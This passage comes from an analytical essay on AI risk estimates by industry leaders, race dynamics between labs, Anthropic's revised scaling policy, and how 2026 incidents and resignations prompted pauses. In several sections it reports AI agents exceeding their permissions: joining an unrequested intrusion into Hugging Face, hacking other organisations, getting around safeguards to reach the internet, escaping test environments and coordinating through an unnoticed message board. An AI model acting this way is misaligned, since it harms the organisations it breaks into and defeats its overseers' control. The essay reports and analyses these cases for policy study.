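| Speaker | Date | Figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | July 2023 | "maybe 10% or 20%" | "this will go wrong" |
| | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk, xAI | October 2024 | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" |
| | 2025 | 20%, "maybe" 10% | Annihilation of humanity in five to ten years |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2015 | None | Superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's existence |
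| Sundar Pichai, Google | 2025 | None | The underlying risk is "actually pretty high" |

Fortune (2023) reported the interview in which Amodei gave his first figure and also guessed that things would go really well. His range of 10–25%, quoted earlier, was for a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that when an interviewer asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance of things going really badly and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well". Those figures add up to 100%, leaving no room for a middling outcome, so he probably wasn't offering a careful forecast. None of his three answers is an estimate of the probability of extinction.

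Musk has been more specific about the outcome. He was raising billions for xAI when he told a conference in Riyadh that there was a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). Months later, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how likely it was that killer robots would annihilate humanity, and Musk gave the 2025 answer in the table (Damian Reilly, *The Spectator*). Taken literally, that answer means a yearly risk of 1% to more than 4%. In July 2025, after releasing a new model, he said AI would most likely be good, but that he would like to be alive to see it even if it wasn't.

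Altman's phrase comes from a blog post he wrote before he helped found OpenAI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt, quote it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* as evidence that company leaders share their fears. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather give up superintelligence than create it at the expense of human control, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Someone could share that priority at almost any estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

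Others in the industry reject the whole discussion of catastrophic risk. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has compared the intelligence of today's AI to a cat's and argues that systems based on large language models will never rival a human's, according to To Vima. If he is right, dangerous AI will not come from the method that most worries Amodei, though people could still build it another way. The investor Marc Andreessen has called people who warn of doom "a cult", Fortune (2024) reports. His firm has invested billions in AI companies, including OpenAI and xAI, so he has at least as much of a financial interest in his view as Amodei has in his.

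The executives may also mean less by their numbers than the public assumes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says a 10% p(doom) inside an AI lab may be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty" about a technology without precedent. In Lohn's terms, this would be a low Belief in catastrophe with a high Plausibility. Such uncertainty is still hardly reassuring in people who are about to build the technology.

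### "Someone less careful would build it"

*Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, said Amodei shouldn't be in charge of Anthropic if he really thinks AI could wipe people out. His remark assumes that the world would be safer without Anthropic, and executives who fear AI generally deny this about their own companies. According to Scher and colleagues, Musk has indicated that he takes part in AI development because superintelligence would arrive even without him.

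Suppose that without a certain careful company, the world faces a 20% risk of catastrophe from whoever first builds superintelligence. The careful company has a one-in-four chance of being first, and its system would carry a 10% risk, so its presence lowers the overall risk to 17.5%. But it also adds a competitor, which may leave every company, including the careful one, less time for safety work. If that adds three percentage points to everyone's risk, the overall figure is 20.5%, and the careful company should have stayed out. The argument for taking part therefore works only if the company's care lowers the risk by more than the haste it causes raises it. Amodei concedes that such haste exists in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field" and presents this as a tension Anthropic has managed imperfectly.

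Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that in 2022 the company held back its first Claude model for about six months because it didn't want to start a race. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic's restraint may have delayed the race a little, but the company couldn't prevent it alone.

The argument for entering the race to keep it out of worse hands gets weaker as more companies use it. If five companies enter for this reason, each may sincerely believe it is the most careful, but at most one can be right, and the race has five more competitors. Amodei has at least denied thinking that only Anthropic can build AI safely. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attributed that view to him, Amodei called the claim an "outrageous lie" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*).

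### Influence over standards

Amodei also claims that a leading company can improve how its rivals behave, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice that attracts recruits, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in adopting the practice.

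In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, according to Anthropic's review of the policy's effects (2026). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, reports that eleven other companies had done the same by early 2026, and that legislators in California, New York and the EU drew on the same idea. Governments were also asking for such policies, so it's hard to know how many of these companies would have written one anyway.

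But a company can influence safety practices without having the most powerful model. Amodei says in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, with less force, for a company that isn't in the lead. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, picks up this point in his reply. He says Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence by doing so itself, when it could promote good practice from second place. He also thinks that even the best current practices are far from adequate. If so, persuading everyone to adopt them would help, but not enough to justify speeding everyone up.

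Williams and Freund worry that when Anthropic weakens a promise, companies that copied it will weaken theirs too, without adopting whatever Anthropic offered in exchange.

### The benefits of AI

Amodei, who trained as a biologist, says he went into AI because he thought it would become the best way to find treatments for disease. His father died of an illness that became curable soon afterwards, and Lichtenberg reports that, given this history, Amodei resents the suggestion that he wants to hold back progress.

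If AI will bring cures, delaying it will lead to deaths that it could have prevented. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths from the moment it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would lead to 20 million more deaths. That is the same expected loss as a 0.25% chance of everyone dying. A year's delay is therefore justified, even counting only people now alive, if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, the delay needs to remove only a little over a fortieth of it, but for someone who puts it at 0.1%, even removing all of it would not justify the delay.

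The benefits of AI are a good argument against giving it up forever and, for people with low risk estimates, against any long delay. They do little to justify haste for people with estimates like Amodei's, unless a year of extra safety work would achieve almost nothing. A company that builds superintelligence also takes the risk on behalf of people who may prefer to wait, unlike a patient with a fatal disease who chooses a risky treatment.

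### Amodei's rejection of the dice

In November 2026 Amodei wrote that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He objected to people imagining AI development as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and called this view fundamentally wrong. In his view, whether a terrorist can use a model to make a weapon depends on the safeguards around it. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He added that well-built AI can also help defend against badly built AI, and that with the right choices the risks can become very small.

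Amodei is right that the probability of catastrophe isn't a fixed property of the technology, but someone who believes this can still need an estimate. If the risk is 5% when developers behave carefully and 45% when they don't, and each is equally likely, the overall estimate is 25%. If laws made careful behaviour 90% likely, the estimate would fall to 9%. Such an estimate includes a forecast of how people will behave, and Amodei controls the behaviour of only one company.

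Mowshowitz mainly objects to the 5%. He calls Amodei's position the "operational excellence" theory, meaning that good management and moderate caution are enough to make AI safe. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he thinks Amodei's essay gives no argument that they will work for superintelligence and only asserts it. If nobody knows how to control such a system, the risk with careful developers might be 40% instead of 5%, and the overall estimate would be 42.5%. Being careful would then make little difference unless it meant not building the system.

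This seems to be the central disagreement, and statements from within Anthropic give Mowshowitz some support. Hubinger said in September that the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei, in his essay that month, admitted that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside the models. Neither statement proves that the problem is unsolvable, but "very small" is a strong claim about the risks of a system that its builders mostly don't understand.

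Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop building AI if it ever ceased to believe it could do so safely. This is the closest he comes to giving a threshold for action, and he doesn't put a number on it. Mowshowitz asks why anyone should expect the company to notice if it could no longer build AI safely. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be a good idea if every country and company joined it. Amodei argues against a pause on the grounds that authoritarian states might build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that safe development is possible. A worldwide pause would remove the first reason, so Amodei's answer would show how much weight he gives the other two.

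Amodei has changed his mind about the pace of AI development, apparently more because of events than because of any revised probability. In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that much stronger action should wait for stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". By September he wanted the industry to slow down, citing the speed of recent progress and the attack on Hugging Face.

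### The cost-loss rule for a company

The same rule that gave thresholds for governments can show what a company would do if it cared only about its own value. Suppose a company is worth $1.3 trillion, a little less than the roughly $1.5 trillion at which investors valued Anthropic when it went public in November 2026. For $10 billion it can take a precaution that removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy it along with everyone else. The precaution pays if the risk is above

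$10 billion / (0.1 × $1.3 trillion) ≈ 7.7%.

The same precaution is worth its cost to the American public, whose lives are worth $3.3 quadrillion at the official rate, if the risk is above about 0.003%. The company's threshold is about 2,500 times higher because it counts only a small part of the loss. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and AI researchers' 2023 median of 5% both fall between the two thresholds, so at either estimate the public should want the precaution even though the company should refuse to pay for it.

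At a risk estimate of 25%, a purely selfish company would pay for the precaution, assuming it removes a tenth of the risk from all AI. If rivals carry on as before, the precaution may remove only a hundredth of that risk.

| Whose loss counts | Threshold if a tenth of the risk goes | Threshold if a hundredth goes |
|---|---|---|
| The company's value | 7.7% | 77% |
| An owner's stake, plus a life worth nine times as much to the owner | 0.77% | 7.7% |
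| The lives of the American public | 0.003% | 0.03% |

The middle row accounts for the fact that executives and shareholders would die too, which the simple calculation leaves out. The multiple it uses, nine, is invented and probably low. At $10 million a life, an American with $60,000 values their life at over 160 times their wealth, though the multiple is surely lower for billionaires. Even so, an owner who believes in a 10% risk and values their own survival has reason to pay for the precaution in either column. If such owners don't pay, they may doubt that the precaution works or not really believe the 10%, and ordinary greed is a poor explanation.

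The cost of delay could be a better explanation. If the precaution held up a new model for months and rivals took a tenth of the company's value, the cost would be at least $130 billion. The company's threshold would then reach 100%, and no estimate could justify the precaution on financial grounds. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a six-week delay in training its next model, but this is weak evidence that investors didn't see the delay as very costly. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that an index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, so funds that track them had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay.

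Liability has a limited effect on this result. Courts can make a company pay for a disaster only if the courts survive it, so liability gives the company a reason to prevent smaller catastrophes. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so liability gives a company worth $1.3 trillion no more reason to prevent a $10 trillion disaster than a $1.3 trillion one. Reputation could matter more, because customers may prefer a company they trust, and Amodei's account of recruitment suggests that talented staff may too. If a precaution attracts enough customers and staff to cover its cost, it is worth taking whatever the probability of catastrophe, so a company that takes it hasn't necessarily acted on its risk estimate.

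### The race between developers

Two AI companies can keep racing each other even if both fear a catastrophe. Suppose each is worth $1 trillion and the risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither pauses. If both pause for safety work, the risk falls to 5%. If only one pauses, the risk falls to 9% and the company that pauses loses half of its value to the other. The table gives the first company's expected value in each case.

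| | The rival pauses | The rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| The first company pauses | $0.95 trillion | $0.46 trillion |
| The first company carries on | $1.37 trillion | $0.90 trillion |

Whatever the rival does, the first company is better off carrying on. The rival is in the same position, so both carry on, and each ends up with $0.90 trillion when it could have had $0.95 trillion.

This explains the behaviour of companies that care about their own value, but not of one that cares about everybody. In the example, pausing alone costs a company less than half a trillion dollars and lowers the risk by one percentage point, a reduction worth $33 trillion to the American public. A public-spirited company should therefore pause even if its rival doesn't. To justify carrying on, it has to argue that pausing alone wouldn't lower the risk at all.

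Anthropic makes that argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It says that if one developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the responsible ones could no longer do research on the most advanced systems. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had stopped.

How much time a pause by one company would gain depends largely on whether that company is ahead. Amodei says that America's frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A pause by the leader might therefore delay the frontier by a few months, until the next company caught up, while a pause by a company in second place wouldn't delay it at all. Scher and colleagues estimate that even if the whole United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A few months could be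 valuable if the leader had a particular safety problem it could fix in that time, but they wouldn't be enough to work out how to control superintelligence.

A joint pause would avoid the problem, but the companies can't easily arrange one. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing development, on condition that all the leading laboratories took part and could show that they had slowed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, this would require a way for competitors to check on one another, an agreed definition of "too fast", and a body with the authority to call a halt. None of these existed. American competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to hold back a product look like a cartel. Amodei has asked the government for an exemption.

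Some doubt that the offers are sincere. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Tech Trenches describes the June proposal as a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. That is a fair criticism of any promise that depends on everyone else, but a company that really wanted a joint pause would make the same promise, so outsiders can learn very little from it. Anthropic's actions on its own are better evidence. In November it began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, while Amodei recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.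 Comparing the two periods gives a rough measure of how much caution Anthropic thinks it can exercise alone.

### The dropped promise to pause

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up with the models' abilities (quoted in PC Gamer). On 24 February 2026, the company replaced the policy with a version without this promise. Semafor reports that an executive said it made no sense for the company to bind itself unilaterally "if competitors are blazing ahead".

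Anthropic gave three further reasons. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but the results were ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Governments had also done less than it had hoped. Finally, a single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards in the old policy. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model from theft by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

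The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund note that a footnote had always allowed Anthropic to relax its precautions because of a competitor. In the first version, the footnote applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version extended it to any competitor that was about to reach a dangerous level of ability without equivalent safeguards. The promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a very expensive response or a halt.

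Anthropic now promises to delay if it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have made their own models safe, in which case it will match them. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, which is the situation the company says it expects and the most dangerous one. The July 2026 revision kept the appendix on competitors. The policy still allows Anthropic to delay in other circumstances, as it did that November, but no longer requires it to.

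Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They thought a pause would have credibly signalled danger and might have spurred governments to act, whereas a report admitting to an unacceptable risk, published alongside a new model, would not have the same effect. They came to view the change more favourably because Anthropic also promised regular reports on its risks, and because they had never thought it likely to pause. They prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it will break. They add that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it had by then.

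Anthropic had already revised a voluntary commitment. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, and the warning signs that would call for them, before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released a model under the third level without having published those warning signs. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". The company had announced the revision in advance and may have had good reasons for it, but a promise it can rewrite is poor evidence of what it will do when the promise becomes hard to keep.

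### How staff act on their own numbers

At least ten people had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology by June 2025, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Coxon quit for the same reason in September 2026. Hubinger publicly backed Coxon's warning but stayed at Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee the day after Coxon resigned. He warned at the time that he expects humanity to lose control permanently if anyone builds superintelligence without better methods.

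These three could agree about the probability and still be right, by their own standards, to act differently. Suppose an alignment researcher thinks that their work lowers the risk by one in 100,000 but also raises it by two in 100,000, by making the company's products more reliable and improving its reputation. They should leave, but if the figures were reversed, they should stay. Raising the overall estimate from 10% to 20% might double both effects, but it wouldn't change which is larger. Someone who works on making models more powerful would find it harder to justify staying, since most of that work raises the risk.

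The effect of a worried safety researcher's resignation also depends on who replaces them. If the company hires someone equally good but less worried, the research continues, but there is one fewer person to object when a launch looks dangerous. Departures can also change what a company believes about the risk. If five members of a ten-person team put the risk at 5% and the other five put it at 25%, the average is 15%. If three of the more worried members resign, the average falls to about 11%. An executive who asks the team for its view will then hear a lower estimate, even though the technology is no safer.

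People who stay have reasons besides their influence on the risk. The work is interesting, and many of them own shares in some of the most valuable companies in the world. The belief that their jobs make humanity safer is very convenient for them, although it may still be true. They could test it by writing down in advance what would make them leave, such as a particular kind of accident or the company's refusal to delay a model that its own safety team thought unsafe. Coxon's resignation was easier for the public to interpret than Hubinger's decision to stay, because resigning requires an obvious sacrifice. But people took Hubinger's warning seriously partly because he still worked at the company and had more to lose by giving it.

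## How incidents and insiders' warnings set off action

Coxon resigned in the second half of 2026, when AI companies also paused training, legislators proposed bans, and President Trump signed an agreement on AI safety. Estimates of 10% or more had been public since at least 2023, so they can't explain the timing on their own. The other possible explanations are incidents, insiders' testimony, findings about what AI systems can do, and public pressure.

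### Focusing events and near misses

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how disasters change what governments pay attention to. He describes a focusing event as sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of the event at about the same time. One of his cases is the 1989 wreck of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills, and it passed a law the year after the wreck. Birkland also found that disasters have more effect where an organised group of experts or campaigners is ready to use them.

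An incident that does little damage may not prompt action. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, define a near miss as a good outcome that depended on chance. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers tend to count near misses as successes and feel safer afterwards. In one of their experiments, participants had to decide whether to drive a simulated Mars rover on when a severe sandstorm was almost certain. All of them read that such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Half also read that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three-quarters of that half drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

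Surviving a few storms is some evidence that the 40% figure is too high, since a rover facing that risk in each storm would have only a 22% chance of getting through three. But the participants who drove on seem to have accepted the 40% and minded it less, which is why Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they calculate. The effect also appears outside simulations. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that people who had narrowly escaped a flood or hurricane took fewer precautions the next time, and that the studies included professional risk experts as well as the public.

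A near miss can also alarm people, depending on how they interpret it. In the 2012 experiments, participants who saw one as a disaster that didn't happen took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article from the American workplace health association AIHA, calls the first kind "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". Residents may conclude that their town is safe if a hurricane turns away from it, but someone who left their car a minute before a tree fell on it will probably conclude that they were in danger. According to the article, reassurance is much more common.

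An incident that hurts nobody can still justify more concern, because it can raise the estimate of how often incidents happen by more than it lowers the estimate of how harmful they are. In an invented example, an official thinks AI agents are equally likely to cause a serious breach once a year or once every twenty years. The official also thinks it equally likely that half or a tenth of these breaches do great damage. After one harmless breach in the first year, the chance that the higher frequency is right rises from 50% to about 93%, while the chance that half of breaches do great damage falls from 50% to 36%. The official should now expect a damaging breach about every 4.4 years instead of every 6.3.

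### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week earlier. In August METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in a security evaluation had joined the attack, though nobody had asked them to.

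OpenAI responded within weeks, announcing on 18 August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Its president, Greg Brockman, later said that the company had temporarily moved a quarter of its product engineers to security work, according to Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман предупреди за опасността AI да поеме контрола* (which misdates the intrusion to August). The incident was clearly the main reason for this response, since OpenAI and everyone else had learned from it that OpenAI's systems would do something the company had not authorised.

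Publicity seems to have mattered as much as the incident. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several similar cases. After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed a case on 5 August. Google disclosed only on 18 September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. Legislators could not respond in May because they didn't know about the intrusions. Birkland requires that officials and the public learn of a focusing event at the same time, so companies have some control over which incidents become focusing events.

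The staff letter of July 2026 came out in the same weeks, before the full findings on Hugging Face. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes its signers as wanting the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", a weaker request than a slowdown. They were responding at least partly to AI's growing ability to do AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the letter had already started a debate about when to slow down, and that many people in that debate became far more alarmed as details of the intrusion emerged. One detail was that OpenAI had for months trained models that could use a shared message board, and noticed this only after the attack.

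### Coxon's resignation and the reaction in Washington

Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity when he left. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that several current employees supported his warning, including Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years". Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

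These legislators had known about the Hugging Face intrusion for seven weeks. It had led to one notable bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, but no comparable rush of statements. This suggests that the testimony prompted legislators to speak out in a way the incident had not. The testimony was also easier to follow than a technical report. But the incidents probably made the warnings more credible. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) points out that the warnings followed cases of agents hacking outside systems and of safety researchers quitting.

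There is little sign that Hubinger's 10% estimate itself influenced Congress. Coxon's post contained no probability, and the members quoted by Solender and BNN Bloomberg called for action without mentioning one. An anonymous senior Democrat on a committee thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. This member still supported a select committee because it would save staff the trouble of learning about AI, a reason unrelated to the size of the risk.

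Calling for action is also easy. The House had only four more days in session before the November election, and its Republican leaders scheduled a narrow bill on data centres instead. Trump denied that there was anything to worry about. Many Democrats said they would deal with AI in 2027 if they won a majority.

### What changed Amodei's mind

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. He gives two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down, neither of which is Coxon's resignation. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, which he treats as a vulnerable near miss. He concedes that the attack is easy to dismiss because the agents hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But he argues that more capable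 agents with the same disregard for instructions could have caused a catastrophe, and he fears that within six to twelve months a group of such agents could take over much of the internet.

A capability finding and an incident therefore led him to change his position, at least by his own account. The change also met the condition he had set in January, though that condition was vague.

He also argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had. By 2026, he thinks, models had begun to misbehave in ways worth studying, so researchers could use the extra time well. Under the cost-loss rule, this difference could justify a change of policy even if the risk stayed the same. If a year's delay would have removed 1% of the risk in 2023 and would remove 20% now, the probability needed to justify it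 is one-twentieth of what it was.

Coxon may have influenced when Amodei published, even if he didn't change Amodei's views. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argues that the resignation had made safety a mainstream concern, so Amodei could expect a good reception. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, all supported Amodei's idea, but the two governments that would have to cooperate did not. Trump rejected it because "whoever wins AI wins", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold China back.

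### The end of September

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again later that month. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it did so after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier cases in which agents had probed American government websites, but in both accounts the pause followed incidents. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that OpenAI later said the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow similar standards. In the simple two-company race described in the previous section, neither company would ever pause alone. OpenAI did, perhaps because another public intrusion would have hurt it more than losing a few weeks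 of training.

On 28 September the press reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the stated cause was that the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. The model had not yet harmed anyone outside the company. A year earlier, before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI might have released the same model with the same test results, but nobody outside the company can know.

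The next day Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump had called the danger a hoax two weeks earlier, and on the day he signed he vowed never to "stifle" AI, so he had apparently not changed his estimate of the risk. The accord let him answer public worry at no cost to the government and without restricting anyone, which would appeal to him however likely he thought a catastrophe was. In the same week the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a response more to accidents than to a forecast of extinction.

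### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November looks like the best example of acting before harm occurs. Amodei said that the company had postponed a new model to improve its security and alignment, and that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes him as saying the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

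Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for a single new model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) confirms that smaller-scale research continued. Amodei wrote in a footnote that this work would recover some of the lost time but not most of it, according to the Russian magazine Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. Several reports overstate what the company did. Nolan's article is headlined *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), and Common Dreams (2026) reports that Anthropic was "halting development" of its most advanced models.

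The announcement also came well after the decision. Anthropic had disclosed the delay on 26 October in the prospectus for its stock market listing. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company said then that the delay was meant to better protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and other intellectual property from theft. Events after 26 October therefore can't explain the decision.

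| Possible influence | Date | Could it have prompted the decision to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face | 21 July | Yes |
| Anthropic's disclosure of its own models' intrusions | 30 July | Yes |
| Coxon's resignation | 8 September | Yes |
| METR's report that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed | 5 November | Only if Anthropic knew the findings early |
| Statement by safety groups that Anthropic is not a safe lab | Mid-November | No |
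| Protest by more than 100 people at its offices | 19 November | No |
| Rumours that its AI could break encryption | 28–29 November | No |

METR's researchers had worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, so managers may well have known the main findings before the report appeared. The protest and the safety groups' statement could still have influenced how Amodei presented the delay. Nolan writes that the company had been losing the support of the AI safety community, and an essay about caution was one way to regain some of it.

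Even if no specific incident caused the delay, as Anthropic claims, incidents may still have influenced the decision. In September Amodei had urged every frontier company to act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. The prospectus disclosed that four of Anthropic's models had got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. After that the company suspended some of its security tests and paused its riskier training. When a company with this record tightens its security, it is acting before a catastrophe but after several smaller warnings.

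The reason in the prospectus is weak evidence that the delay was a response to the risk of extinction, because a company that thought AI harmless would still want to stop thieves from copying a product worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The work on alignment is better evidence of concern about catastrophe, though customers also want models that follow instructions. The delay shows that the company will give something up before a disaster happens, but Amodei attaches no probability to the decision, so it doesn't show that the company acted on an estimate.

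### Marketing, the share price and the cost

Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, argues that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 kept coming in the same week as a product launch or a financing event, but the timing of the September and November essays could easily be a coincidence. The September essay came ten days before a new model, and the November one eleven days after the stock market listing. From 1 September to 30 November, Anthropic released major models on 22 September and 9 November, filed its prospectus on 26 October and listed its shares on 19 November. Of the 91 days in that period, 70 were within eleven days of at least one of these events, so an essay published on a random day would have had about a 77% chance of falling that close to one.

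Anthropic's descriptions of the delay to different audiences are better evidence for the sceptics. The prospectus presented it as a risk that might slow the company and reduce its revenue, while the essay presented it as an example of responsible leadership. In thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, and did not intend to pace frontier development alone. A firm might describe the same decision in both ways without lying, since investors and the public care about different things. Companies are also liable for false statements in a prospectus, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic delayed something. Outsiders still can't check the original start date, and only Anthropic will decide when the delay has achieved its purpose.

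The rise in Anthropic's share price is weak evidence that caution is good publicity. The shares gained 15.9% on the day of the essay, adding about $190 billion to the company's value, but the delay had been public for five weeks. The German analysis *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) mentions other reasons for buying that day, including reports of an announcement about encryption, rumours of high revenue in November and the index funds' purchases described earlier. The price was also very volatile, and had risen by 24% between its low on 25 November and the close two days later, before the essay was published. At most, the figures suggest that investors didn't consider a six-week delay a disaster.

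The sceptics' hardest point to answer is that Anthropic gave up little by delaying. It went on selling its existing models and released new versions on 9 November, during the delay. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic both kept releasing advanced models after their leaders had called for a slowdown. Amodei replies that six weeks is "substantial" when the leading companies are so close together. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up half of it, minus whatever time the smaller projects recovered. Anthropic, which had a staff of about 5,300, was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

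These costs are real but modest for a company that had just raised $81 billion. Precautions that sacrifice little are worth taking even at low probabilities, so a six-week delay is weak evidence of how high Anthropic's estimate is. Someone who put the risk at 1% could have made the same decision. A delay that let a rival take the lead for a year would be much stronger evidence of a high estimate.

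Anthropic has another financial reason to be careful. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes its warning that a serious incident at any AI company could bring "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses". In effect, the company told investors that it expects a focusing event to lead to regulation. If so, it can gain by preventing accidents and persuading its rivals to do the same, even if it is indifferent to the harm accidents do. The precautions would be just as useful, but this motive for taking them depends on the chance of an incident big enough to frighten legislators, not on the chance of extinction.

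### What one sequence of events can show

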